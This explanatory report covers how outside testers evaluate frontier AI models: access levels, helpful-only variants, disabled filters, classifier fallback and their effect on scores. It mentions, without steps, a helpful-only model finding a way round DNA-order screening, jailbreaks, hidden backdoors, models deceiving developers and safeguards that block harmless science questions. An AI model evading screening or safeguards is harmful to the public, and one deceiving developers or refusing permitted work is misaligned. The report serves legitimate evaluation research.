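# Testing AI models through public APIs, before release and without safeguards: what each kind of access can show

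## What outside testers can be given access to

In third-party testing of frontier AI models, people outside the company that built a model measure what it can do, how it tends to behave and how well its protections hold. The testers include government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and non-profit organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio. When a developer keeps a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) on its own servers, testers can work only through the connection the developer gives them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues found in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that most testers have the same public access as ordinary users, and only a select few get earlier or greater access.

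SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how access to a model without refusal training can change a test result. SecureBio tests models for biological risk, and one of its tasks asks an AI agent to design genetic sequences that evade the screening commercial DNA suppliers run on their orders. Someone planning hazardous laboratory work with bought DNA might have to get past this screening. Before the model's release in June 2026, OpenAI let SecureBio test two versions of the same checkpoint (a saved version of a model from one moment in its training). The launch candidate, which had gone through refusal training to make it decline harmful requests, refused the task outright. The other version, a helpful-only model that follows instructions without that training, set a new high score. On the large majority of attempts, it found a known method of evading a commercial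 screening algorithm, though SecureBio judged the method inconvenient to carry out in practice.

A customer would send the same request to the public endpoint, the address through which any paying customer reaches a released model with the developer's protections active. The request would be subject to both the model's trained refusal and OpenAI's content filters, which OpenAI had switched off for SecureBio. A tester with an ordinary account would therefore have recorded a refusal without learning whether the model could do the task. Testing only the helpful-only model would have shown that it could, but not what the public can get out of it. A single refusal does not show that either. After the release, SecureBio tested the model's safeguards with BioTIER, a set of benign, dual-use and high-risk biology prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99% of the safe prompts properly but refused only 66% of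 the high-risk ones, where the best systems refuse over 90%.

### The path of a request

"Safeguards" are the mechanisms between a customer's request and the answer: refusal training, filters, rerouting, account checks and monitoring. Products differ in which of these they include, but the usual order is as follows.

Suppose the DNA-screening request arrives through an API (application programming interface), the channel by which a customer's software sends requests to a model. The developer first checks the account. OpenAI at first opened GPT-5.6 Sol only to a limited set of trusted organisations, so requests from anyone else would have stopped at this step. An input classifier, a separate model commonly called a filter, then screens the request and can block it before the main model processes it. If the request passes, the main model processes it together with the system prompt, the standing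 instructions that the developer or a business customer has placed before the user's words. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is called a chain of thought, and developers often show customers only a summary of it or nothing at all. Refusal training can lead the model to decline at this stage, but it doesn't always produce a complete refusal. When SecureBio (2026) tested the earlier GPT-5.5, the model sometimes declined a task and then supplied part of the solution anyway.

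An output classifier then screens the answer. If either classifier raises a flag, the developer can block the exchange or pass the request to a different model, usually weaker or more restricted, which answers in place of the one the customer asked for. This is called fallback, and a tester who does not know it happened will credit the wrong model with the answer. The consequence of a flag can also depend on the product. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), people using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may be able to review a flagged action, while a flag on a task sent through the API stops the task. An automated test through the API may therefore stop where a person using the app could have continued.

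Many special forms of access change some part of this path. Pre-release access lets a tester through the account check before the public can use the model, to either the final checkpoint or an earlier one. Disabling the filters removes both classifiers and any fallback they trigger. A helpful-only model replaces the model in the middle. Each change can be made without the others, which is easy to miss when a report mentions only that "safeguards were off". In the GPT-5.5 test, OpenAI had disabled the biological content filters but left refusal training in place. SecureBio therefore sorted the refusals in its agent tests into "content filter" and "model refusal", and found only model refusals on the new model.

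The distinction between capability and propensity runs along the same line. Capability is what a model can do when a tester works hard to get it out; propensity is what it tends to do unprompted. The work of getting it out is elicitation, and AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, listed its main methods:

- rewording the prompt
- adjusting settings such as the randomness of the output
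- fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples from the domain under test
- building software around the model that gives it tools or repeated attempts
- breaking the safeguards

Testers have to do the last of these only because the developer has left the safeguards on. AISI wrote that even with all five, it had a long way to go before it could claim to reach the same ceiling as a well-motivated actor.

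### A ladder with two further axes

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code does not specify what that means in practice. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a taxonomy to fill this gap, organized mainly by depth of access to the model.

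| Depth | What the tester can do |
|---|---|
| None before release | Test the commercial product only |
| Black-box | Query the model before release and see its outputs; sample several checkpoints; use a helpful-only version; read the raw chain of thought; switch the classifiers on and off |
| Grey-box | Fine-tune on the tester's own data without filtering; change how the system picks each next word; see the probabilities behind the output and some internal activity; see how the classifiers respond |
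| White-box | View and change the model's internal states in full; fine-tune towards any objective the tester defines; inspect and test the classifiers apart from the model |

When testers have only the public API, the deployed guardrails can hide what the model is capable of, rate limits may keep testers from collecting enough answers for sound statistics, and any dangerous finding comes after the public already has the model. Black-box access before release solves the timing problem, and access to a helpful-only version also removes much of the guardrail problem. But testers can still try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so their results depend on which elicitation techniques they use. Black-box methods have also proved unreliable at finding backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour).

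Grey-box access lets a tester read the probabilities behind an answer instead of estimating them by asking repeatedly. It also allows fine-tuning, which can bring out behaviour that prompting misses. White-box access adds the activations, the numbers that pass through the model as it works, and the gradients, which show how a change inside the model would alter its output. Attacks that use these have uncovered harmful behaviour that questions and answers alone did not, but that evidence comes from models whose weights are public. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model, so the claim that white-box access gives the most accurate assessment of closed models is only an extrapolation, though a reasonable one. Each increase in access also gives the tester more information that could leak or that a thief could use.

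The taxonomy separates depth of access from two other things, one of which is the information testers receive. This covers training data, deployment configuration, the developer's internal evaluations and safety mitigations, each at a minimal, substantial or comprehensive level. For internal evaluations, the minimal level is an assertion, as when OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. The substantial level includes a description of the methods and sample sizes, and the comprehensive level includes full reports and transcripts. Such information changes how testers interpret results. For example, a tester who has seen the system prompt can tell whether a model failed a dangerous question because it lacked the ability or because it was instructed not to answer.

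The remaining axis is time, which ranges from no days before release to more than 20 business days. The three axes affect one another, but more of one can't always make up for less of another. A tester with one week cannot make much use of extensive documentation. Token probabilities (how likely the model is to produce each possible next word or piece of a word) can partly make up for a short test, because they give more reliable statistics from fewer samples. But if only white-box methods can find a backdoor, more documentation will not help.

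From these axes Charnock and colleagues built three access levels:

- **AL1** combines black-box access with minimal information and at least 20 business days. They suggest it for minor updates and models of low systemic risk.
- **AL2** adds unfiltered fine-tuning, control over sampling, token probabilities and the classifiers' responses, with substantial information. It suits releases with a significant jump in capability, and they think it "clearly within reach" for developers today.
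- **AL3** adds white-box access, comprehensive information and more than 20 business days, for step changes in capability or cases where the decision to deploy hangs on the result.

They match the levels to the code's terms "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. They acknowledge that the code is open to interpretation and that they could judge current practice only from public documents.

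The level names are slightly misleading, because AL1 sounds like a minimum but includes helpful-only versions, raw chains of thought and several checkpoints. Even its "minimal" information covers the architecture of the filters and figures for their performance. Testers often get less than this in practice. SecureBio had its GPT-5.5 checkpoints for one week, with the refusal training still on. The fullest arrangements that Brundage and colleagues knew of in January 2026 were roughly as deep as AL1 and open to a handful of testers. They included helpful-only models and chain-of-thought access, but otherwise consisted of testing through an API, limited non-public documents, one staff interview and private attestations from the company.

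### The same access under different names

Brundage and colleagues, writing about auditing whole companies, sort access differently. They also use black-box, grey-box and white-box levels, each including the one before, but they add a separate "outside-the-box" class. This class includes training data, source code, logs and organisational records, as well as helpful-only models and custom fine-tuning. An appendix to the same paper lists types of access in six categories: access to the system itself, information about the system, the company's governance records, operational observation, feedback from outsiders, and public information. In that list, helpful-only models count as system access instead.

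| What the tester gets | Charnock and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues, levels | Brundage and colleagues, list of types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | Black-box | Outside-the-box | System access |
| Raw chain of thought | Black-box | Grey-box | System access (model internals) |
| Fine-tuning on own data | Grey-box | Outside-the-box | System access |
| Token probabilities | Grey-box | Grey-box | System access (sampling interface) |

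Both placements of the helpful-only model make sense. A tester uses it like any black box, by sending text and reading what comes back, but the developer never sells it, so it is not part of the product an auditor has come to examine. A report that gives only the label is ambiguous, because "black-box access", as Charnock and colleagues use the term, covers both a tester whose every request passes through live filters to a model that refuses and a tester who has a helpful-only model, no filters and the full reasoning text. The first can measure what gets past the safeguards and the second can measure what the model is able to do, so their scores should not be listed together.

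Readers need to know which checkpoint the developer provided, which safeguards were active, what the tester could see and change, what the developer disclosed, and how long the access lasted. The appendix of Brundage and colleagues is useful here because it lists each type of access separately, with a short description and, for a few, the purpose. Testers need the production version, with all mitigations in place, to assess real-world behaviour, and the low-mitigation version to measure capability without refusals distorting the results. The appendix also lists the routing rules of systems made of several models, without which testers may not see that a request has fallen back to another model.

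### How testers came to ask for these things

In 2024 critics complained that developers barely used outside evaluators. METR, then called ARC Evals, had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023 and seemed to have had no special access since. Critics could at first point to only one recent case, in which Google DeepMind shared a model with AISI. They had overlooked another, in which Google gave outside groups a checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro for some weeks and let them turn its safety filters down or off. Developers had a practical objection, since Anthropic had said that working with METR required significant science and engineering support from Anthropic itself. The critics' best argument was that, for each safeguard, a developer should either switch it off for the testers or claim outright that it will hold against users and let the testers judge that claim.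 Otherwise the safeguard hampers testers without making skilled attackers, who will find a way round it, any less dangerous.

That complaint no longer describes the leading developers, though the argument about safeguards has lasted. By October 2024, AISI had run several pre-deployment tests and listed what it had found it needed. It asked for a helpful-only version alongside the version the developer meant to deploy, the ability to turn safeguards on and off, and access to a fine-tuning API, a service that trains a closed model further on a customer's examples without releasing its weights. It also wanted regular technical discussions with the people who knew the model best, the results of internal evaluations for calibration, enough time, and guarantees that the company would not log its test questions. The list already covered, in outline, most of the January 2026 taxonomy.

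There is still no common rule on how much of this access a developer must provide. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) found evaluators working without shared standards for their dealings with AI companies or for what their reports include. Several have voluntarily adopted AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions with questions about the terms of each test, and SecureBio has published its own principles, which build on AEF-1. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with employee-like access. Neither ladder includes this kind of arrangement. The closest description is in the part of the appendix by Brundage and colleagues that covers decision logs, staff interviews and attendance at meetings.

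## How refusals, filters and rerouting change a public endpoint's score

Most benchmarks award a point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so a refusal scores the same as a mistake. The total is also the same whether the model declined because of its refusal training or a classifier stopped the request first. *Fallbacks*, a page in UK AISI's documentation for its testing software Inspect, says that a refused task typically scores zero, which is "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task". Testers can recover part of the missing information by counting refusals separately from mistakes.

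### What a score with refusals can establish

Suppose a model answers a share *a* of the questions correctly and refuses a share *r*. Its capability on the test is the score it would get, with the same prompts and tools, if it never refused. That score is at least *a*, if it would have got every refused question wrong, and at most *a* + *r*, if it would have got them all right.

Say a model gets 52 of 100 questions right and 18 wrong, and refuses the other 30. Its capability is then between 52% and 82%, depending on how many of the refused questions it could have answered correctly. Scoring only the questions it answered gives 52 out of 70, or 74%, but this estimate holds only if the refused questions are as hard for the model as the ones it answered. The general formula is *a*/(1 − *r*), where *a* is the fraction of all questions the model got right and *r* is the fraction it refused.

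There is usually reason to doubt that, because safeguards pick out questions by subject and not at random. On a virology test they might stop mainly the specialised questions. If the model would have got only 12 of the 30 right, its capability is 64%. A crude filter might instead stop easy textbook questions that happen to mention a dangerous pathogen, and if the model would have got 27 of those right, its capability is 79%. The number of refusals alone can't settle which of these is closer. (The range also leaves out ordinary sampling error, which on 100 questions adds up to about ten points either way.)

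OpenAI uses the upper end of the range in its own biology testing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for the August versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, includes a test of 60 multiple-choice questions on laboratory know-how that is hard to find in writing. The models refused some of these or gave "safe completions", answers that leave out part of what the question asked for. OpenAI therefore reported both the original scores and the scores with every refusal and safe completion counted as a success. Luna scored 82.97% by the second method, above the 80% that OpenAI took from its panel of experts.

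This is the cautious way to count for a decision about safeguards. If the upper figure had stayed below 80%, OpenAI could have concluded that Luna would not have passed even without refusals. A figure just above 80% is much less informative because it doesn't show whether Luna could have correctly answered the questions it refused. To find out, OpenAI would have to test a version that doesn't refuse.

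### When a different model answers

Fallback complicates this because a flagged question can still earn a point, but with another model's answer. If *f* is the share of questions that went to the fallback model, then:

observed score = (1 − *f*) × requested model's score + *f* × fallback model's score

Suppose a tester observes a score of 60% and knows that a quarter of the questions went to the fallback model and that it got 45% of those right. The fallback model contributed 0.25 × 45, or 11.25 points. The other 48.75 points came from the requested model, which answered three quarters of the test, so it got 65% of its own questions right.

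That 65%, like the shortcut in the previous example, is the requested model's score on only the questions that no safeguard stopped. It applies to the whole test only if the rerouted questions were as hard as the rest. Without that assumption, the requested model's capability could be anywhere between 48.75% and 73.75%.

The 45% also has to be the fallback model's score on the rerouted questions. Its published score on the whole benchmark is easier to find but may be quite different. If *f* is 25%, a ten-point error in the fallback score shifts the answer by about three points. The shift is proportional to *f*/(1 − *f*), so if *f* is 75%, the same error shifts the answer by 30 points.

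*Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), by Vals AI, a company that runs its own benchmark tests of commercial models, gives enough detail to try this on real results. Vals AI tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as fallbacks, then recalculated the scores with every fallback-assisted task counted as a failure. Terminal-Bench 2.1 consists of tasks that an agent carries out at a computer's command line. SRE Bench is named after site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. The last three rows below are calculated from Vals AI's figures.

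| | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SRE Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with fallback | 23 of 267 (9%) | 195 of 262 (74%) |
| Score with fallback answers counted | 85.0% | 22.9% |
| Score with fallback-assisted tasks as failures | 79.0% | 10.7% |
| Solved, among tasks without fallback | 211 of 244 (86.5%) | 28 of 67 (41.8%) |
| Solved, among tasks with fallback | 16 of 23 (69.6%) | 32 of 195 (16.4%) |
| Possible range for Fable 5.1 without refusals | 79.0% to 87.6% | 10.7% to 85.1% |

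The safeguards leave a usable measurement of Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench but almost none on SRE Bench. Dropping the rerouted SRE tasks would give the model a score of 41.8%, but that figure covers only the quarter of tasks that didn't trip a classifier. The success rate on the other three quarters was low, which may be because those tasks were harder, because Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 are weaker at this work, or because switching models mid-task hurts performance. The published 22.9% is a fair score for the combination of models, and more than half of it came from tasks on which a fallback model had worked.

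The formula can also be used to check whether published figures are consistent. The DeepLearning.AI article *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* collected results for the earlier Claude Fable 5, including some from Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for AI agents. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone. Where its safeguards diverted work to Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6%. The evaluators said that about 35% of tasks met a refusal, which would make the combined rate 21.0%, but they reported 22.0%. For that rate, *f* would have to be about 15%. The article doesn't explain the gap, but the evaluators may have counted refusals and diversions differently.

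### Why testers often do not know the fallback share

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* documents the most detailed fallback system among the developers discussed here. By default, a request to the API that trips a classifier ends in a refusal. Anthropic sends this as a normal response, with a stop reason of "refusal" and, in most cases, a category such as "cyber" or "bio". A customer who wants an answer anyway has to switch fallback on, and can either list up to three substitute models or let Anthropic choose. (An earlier page, Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons*, advised customers who often met refusals from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to try switching to Sonnet 4 themselves.)

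With fallback on, the response names the model that produced the answer. A marker shows where one model handed over to another, and a usage record lists each attempt. A careful tester on the API can therefore count *f*, but there are several ways to get it wrong:

- After a conversation falls back, Anthropic sends its later turns straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Those turns carry no handover marker, because no model declined them, so a tester who counts only markers will undercount.
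- If a streamed answer is cut off partway, the fallback model continues from the text already written, and the opening of the response still names the requested model. The finished answer then has two authors. Without streaming, the fallback model starts afresh.
- If the fallback model is overloaded, the customer gets the refusal instead. The same test can therefore produce more refusals at a busy time.
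- Anthropic doesn't publish which substitute it chooses for each model and category, so a tester who leaves the choice to Anthropic learns it only from the responses.

Rerouting also depends on where a request is sent. Inspect applies its fallback setting only on Anthropic's API; on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds it ignores the setting and shows a warning. In Anthropic's apps, including its coding tool Claude Code, rerouting was automatic for Fable 5. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had produced the answer.

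Refusals by the model itself are harder to count. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* classes them as ordinary text, but its *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* gives them the same stop reason as a classifier block. If *Handle streaming refusals* is correct, software that checks only stop reasons will record these refusals as wrong answers.

Leaderboard readers know less than the tester. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models on a composite called the Intelligence Index, tested Fable 5 before its launch with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. The label on its entry, *Claude Fable 5*, names both models: "Claude Fable 5 (Max, Opus 4.8 Fallback)". The label on its September 2026 entry, "Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)", shows that fallback was on, but not which model stood in or how often. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, safeguards on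 Opus 5.5 affect only a "narrow set of higher-risk requests", some of which fall back while others are blocked. The page gives no number that could be used in the formula.

A developer's average fallback rate is a poor substitute for the rate on a specific benchmark. Anthropic said at the launch of Fable 5 that fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions, but testers found rates that varied widely by benchmark.

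| Test | Model | Share that met a refusal or fallback | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA (office and professional work) | Fable 5 | 2% of tasks | Artificial Analysis |
| Intelligence Index (ten benchmarks) | Fable 5 | about 8% of tasks | Artificial Analysis |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | Fable 5 | 9% of questions | Artificial Analysis |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Fable 5.1 | 9% of tasks | Vals AI |
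| Agents' Last Exam | Fable 5 | about 35% of tasks | *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* |
| SRE Bench | Fable 5.1 | 74% of tasks | Vals AI |
| ProgramBench (programming) | Fable 5 | 100% | *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* |

A tester who observed a score of 60% and knew that the fallback model scored 45%, but knew only that *f* was between 5% and 50%, would estimate the requested model's score at anywhere from 61% to 75%. For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that fallback served about 4% of output tokens (the pieces of words in which models write) across the Index. That figure can't be used as *f*, which is a share of scored questions. The two shares can differ because a refused question with a short answer and a refused task that runs for hours count equally in the score but use different numbers of tokens.

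ProgramBench is the most extreme case, because with fallback on, every task sent to Fable 5 goes to Opus 4.8. The resulting score is Opus 4.8's and contains no information about Fable 5. There is other evidence about Fable 5, because it shares its underlying model with the more restricted Claude Mythos 5. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, notes that Mythos scored 84% to 93% on ProgramBench and Opus 4.8 scored 79% to 88%.

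### Blocks during long agent tasks

An agent sends many requests during one task, and any of them can trigger a classifier. If a single block ends the run, a low block rate per step becomes a high block rate per task. If each step independently has probability *p* of being blocked, a task of *n* steps runs unblocked with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 2% chance per step and 32 steps, that probability is 0.98³², or 52%.

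The loss depends heavily on task length. With the same 2% chance of a block at each step, an 8-step task runs without a block 85% of the time and a 100-step task 13% of the time. Suppose an agent could solve 70% of the 32-step tasks without blocks, and blocks fall equally on the tasks it would and wouldn't solve. Its measured score would be about 37%. Someone comparing its results on short and long tasks could easily attribute the drop to poor planning.

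In practice, blocks are rarely independent. An agent whose task involves exploit code may trip the filter at almost every step, while one tidying a spreadsheet never does. If the 2% of steps that were blocked all came from 2% of the tasks, the other 98% of tasks would finish. The calculation is therefore useful as a warning about a set of tasks, but the number of blocked runs has to come from the logs.

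The result also depends on what the agent software does after a block. One of Inspect's standard agents stops at a refusal unless the tester sets it to retry, and another retries up to three times. Retrying would almost eliminate blocks that came at random, but it doesn't help when a classifier flags the same text every time.

With fallback on, the run continues, but usually with a different model from that point. Under the same assumptions (2% per step, 32 steps, and Anthropic's routing staying with the fallback model for the rest of the run), the fallback model would handle about 27% of all steps, even though the classifier flagged only 2% of the steps that reached the requested model. About half the runs would use both models. For those runs, neither the formula for single questions nor a list of tasks marked "fallback" can determine how much each model contributed to the result.

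### What the public endpoint is the right thing to test

The public endpoint is still worth testing. For someone deciding whether to buy access, a refusal is a real failure because they can't use the capability it blocks. A test without the classifiers would measure a product that isn't available to them.

Ordinary users of the same model can get different results, depending on whether their refused questions are rerouted to another model. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reported a high rate of refusals on biology and cybersecurity questions, so Vals AI ran the model with Opus 4.8 as fallback. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the combination scored 93.18% and ranked second. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reported that counting refusals as failures lowered the score to 55.56% and the rank to 94th. The 37.6-point difference came from fallback answers, so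 Opus 4.8 must have taken at least 37.6% of the questions. The lower score is close to what a customer would get from the API at its default setting, and the higher one is what someone would get in an app that reroutes automatically. On the Vals Index, which covers economically useful work, the two scores were almost the same, at 75.14% and 74.92%, so a law firm could reasonably ignore an effect that a biology department couldn't.

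Testers can also use the public endpoint to find out whether the safeguards work as shipped. A person who attacks the released product meets all the layers of safeguards together, including any gaps between them. OpenAI's refusal figures for GPT-5.6 cover only the model's answers, and OpenAI evaluated the separate monitors elsewhere. On its test of severe biology prompts, 95.4% of responses from the August version of Sol were "not unsafe". SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk prompts. The two figures don't conflict, since the prompts were different and an answer can be "not unsafe" without being a refusal.

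In a test of safeguards, refusing a harmful request counts as a success, but the tester must also count the harmless requests that are blocked. Anthropic acknowledges that legitimate work can trigger the safeguards in each of its main categories. It charges for biology requests refused before any output, because it measures few false alarms there, but does not charge for cybersecurity requests refused at the same point. This suggests that false alarms are more common in cybersecurity, though Anthropic gives no rates.

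A result of either kind depends on the safeguards in place at the time of the test. Anthropic revised the report on Fable 5 after changing the safeguard on help with developing advanced language models so that it triggered fallback to an Opus model. Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that it allowed searches for vulnerabilities in source code. A difference between the two models' scores on a cybersecurity benchmark could therefore come partly from that exception rather than from skill.

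### The case for testing before and after mitigations

Tests through a public endpoint measure how a model behaves with its safeguards on, but not what it can do without them. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (March 2025) argued that developers should report both results. Their "pre-mitigation model" is in effect a helpful-only model with the filters off. Developers may have to build it specially, because they often train for helpfulness and refusal together. Testers use it to estimate the harm an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards, whether through a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats them), fine-tuning or theft of the weights. Tests of the post-mitigation model show what harmful output it still produces with its safeguards on. Both results are lower bounds, because testers can't find every method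 of elicitation or every jailbreak.

Bowen and colleagues argue that testing only whether a model refuses, or only how capable it is, can lead to the wrong decision. A model that reliably refuses may still be disastrous if someone steals it, while a model that answers every dangerous question may be harmless because its answers are no good. They distinguish four situations.

| | Refuses dangerous requests reliably | Often complies |
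|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous capability found** | Likely safe to offer through an API or as open weights | May be safe to deploy, but needs better safeguards before a more capable successor |
| **Dangerous capability found** | May be safe through a restricted API; the developer must protect the weights and be very careful with fine-tuning | Not safe to deploy until the safeguards are stronger |

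They illustrated this with four models: OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They had no pre-mitigation versions, so they estimated capability from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions. These were written to test knowledge related to weapons while staying harmless enough that the models hardly ever refused. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety classifier rated unsafe. On the multiple-choice questions, o1 and GPT-4o scored 70% to 75%, Claude 55% and Gemini 45%. On the dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied about 50% of the time and the other three 10% to 15%.

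The two measurements separate o1 from GPT-4o, which score equally on knowledge but differ greatly in compliance. That gap in compliance is too large to be due to chance, even with only 39 questions. The differences among the other three models could be due to chance, because 5 compliant answers out of 39 are consistent with a true rate from about 6% to 27%. The measurements are weaker support for deployment decisions, which depend on what chemistry score is considered acceptable. If 60% is unacceptable, GPT-4o should not be deployed and o1 needs strong protection; if up to 80% is acceptable, all four models might be deployable. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge this and don't present the numbers as definitive. Their suggestion that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro might be safe even as open weights goes furthest beyond the evidence, since it rests on a multiple-choice score that they describe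 as a lower bound.

Their method could estimate both quantities from public access because harmless questions got through the safeguards. Such questions now get through less reliably. Fable 5's classifiers blocked more than a third of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a general science test. A tester who used that test as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge could have placed the model's capability only within a range more than 37 points wide. This strengthens the case for giving testers access to a version without safeguards.

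Bowen and colleagues also answer the objection that a developer can make a convincing case for safety by showing either that a model can't do anything dangerous or that it reliably refuses to, without showing both. They reply that testing should also prepare for later models and for the failure of safeguards. That reply is not very strong for a model that is clearly incapable, because its refusal rates matter mainly for its successors. But the objection is much weaker for current models. OpenAI, for example, now treats both GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna as highly capable in biology and cybersecurity, so it can no longer rely on incapability. Bowen and colleagues concede that their proposal addresses misuse but not models that deceive their developers. They also concede that creating a version that doesn't refuse adds a security risk, which they think developers can control by restricting access to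 that version.

With fallback, "after mitigations" can refer to more than one result, a problem that Bowen and colleagues don't consider. Anthropic reported a score of 94% for its new models on GPQA Diamond, as quoted by thezvi. Fable 5 scored 93.18% with fallback and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, so the safeguards appear to lower the score by less than one point or by about 38, depending on the scoring method. A report that gives the two results Bowen and colleagues ask for would need to give the second one both ways, along with the share of questions that another model answered.

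## What helpful-only models and disabled filters measure

To build the "pre-mitigation model" that Bowen and colleagues proposed, a developer has to switch off the filters and also remove the refusals, either by leaving out the training that produces them or by training them out of a finished model. News reports don't always make clear which of these steps the developer took. AISI published the results of its hardest simulated hacking test in December 2026. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) said the models' safeguards were disabled, and Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* said the models lacked the public versions' guardrails against cyberattacks. Either description could refer to disabled filters, a helpful-only model or both.

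### Three ways to remove safeguards

Switching off the classifiers does not change the model's weights, so the model has the same abilities as the released one and still refuses what it was trained to refuse. Google gave outside testers of Gemini 1.5 Pro this kind of access in 2024.

OpenAI runs many of its own safety tests "without system-level safeguards" to check the model's underlying behaviour. On difficult prompts about sexual content, the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol stayed within OpenAI's policy 91.4% of the time, compared with 97.0% for the model it replaced in ChatGPT. In the product, OpenAI adds another layer to stop graphic erotic content from reaching users. The 91.4% was measured without that layer, so users should see fewer failures than in the test.

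The same model weights may behave differently for a tester and a customer. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API with no system prompt. A test with the classifiers off therefore shows how the model would respond to a particular customer only if the tester has the same system prompt and account standing as that customer.

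A helpful-only variant has different weights from the released model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 and *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 both describe their helpful-only versions as models where "safeguards and other harmlessness training were removed". Such a variant shares the released model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns most of what it knows from text, but differs in some of the later training, which shapes how the model uses that knowledge. "Removed" could mean that Anthropic left this training out or that it reversed it afterwards, and the two may not produce the same model.

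A developer can reverse refusal training by training the finished weights further on examples in which the model answers requests it would have refused. The resulting model starts with the benefit of all the released model's training. The extra training can also change other things, such as how carefully the model reasons, and the model may still refuse requests unlike the examples. This variant is the closest to what a thief could make from stolen weights.

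| | Classifiers off | Helpful-only variant | Refusals trained out afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the released model | All the weights, including the effects of refusal training | Pretraining and usually much of the later training | The starting weights |
| Different | No blocks and no fallback | No refusal training, or less of it | Whatever the extra training changed |
| Misuse it resembles most | A user who gets past the filters | A user who gets past the model's refusals as well | Someone who has the weights or unrestricted fine-tuning |

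Removing refusals doesn't restore knowledge that the developer kept out of the training data. AISI studied this kind of data filtering in open-weight protein models in October 2026 and found that it was effective but might not survive fine-tuning. A helpful-only version of a model trained on filtered data might therefore fail a task that it could do after further training on the missing material.

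### Why a helpful-only score is not an upper bound

The score of a model that doesn't refuse may still understate what the model can do. Refusal is only one of several possible reasons for failing a task, and a model that fails under the conditions of one test might succeed under others.

A helpful-only model may still refuse some requests. Testers can count these refusals as successes, as OpenAI did in its biology test, which gives an upper bound on the model's score for those questions, prompts and tools. Partial refusals are harder to count, because a model that withholds one step of a laboratory protocol may get the same score as one that can't supply it.

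A helpful-only model may also be weaker than the released model for reasons unrelated to refusal. If the developer made it from an earlier checkpoint or gave it less of the later training, it may be worse at using tools or following a plan through a long task. Anthropic tested several helpful-only versions of Opus 4.6, several versions with the usual safety training, and the final release candidate. Some did better on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests, and others on cyber or autonomy tests. Anthropic therefore included every version's scores in its assessment, and many of its published results on dangerous capabilities come from whichever version scored highest.

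Reporting the highest score across several versions of a model is a sensible precaution against relying on one weak version, but it makes the results harder to interpret. The best biology score and the best cyber score may belong to different versions, neither of which the public can use. The highest score also tends to be inflated by luck. If three versions each had a true success rate of 60% on a test of 100 questions, and their errors were independent, the best of the three would score about 64% on average. The models may still be capable of more than 64%, because all three may have been tested with the same poor prompts or tools.

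Poor elicitation can make a large difference to test results. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model has to speed up kernels, small programs that run on AI chips, as much as it can. According to system card passages quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup with a new scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools and organises its work. That was more than double its result with Anthropic's standard setup, which would have fallen short of the company's threshold of a 300-fold speedup.

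The number of attempts also affects the result. OpenAI gives its models 16 attempts at each simulated network attack and records a pass if at least one succeeds. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5 both passed a scenario that involves getting around a firewall, but the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol failed it. This may reflect a real loss of skill, but it could also be chance, since a model that succeeds on 5% of attempts would fail all 16 about 44% of the time.

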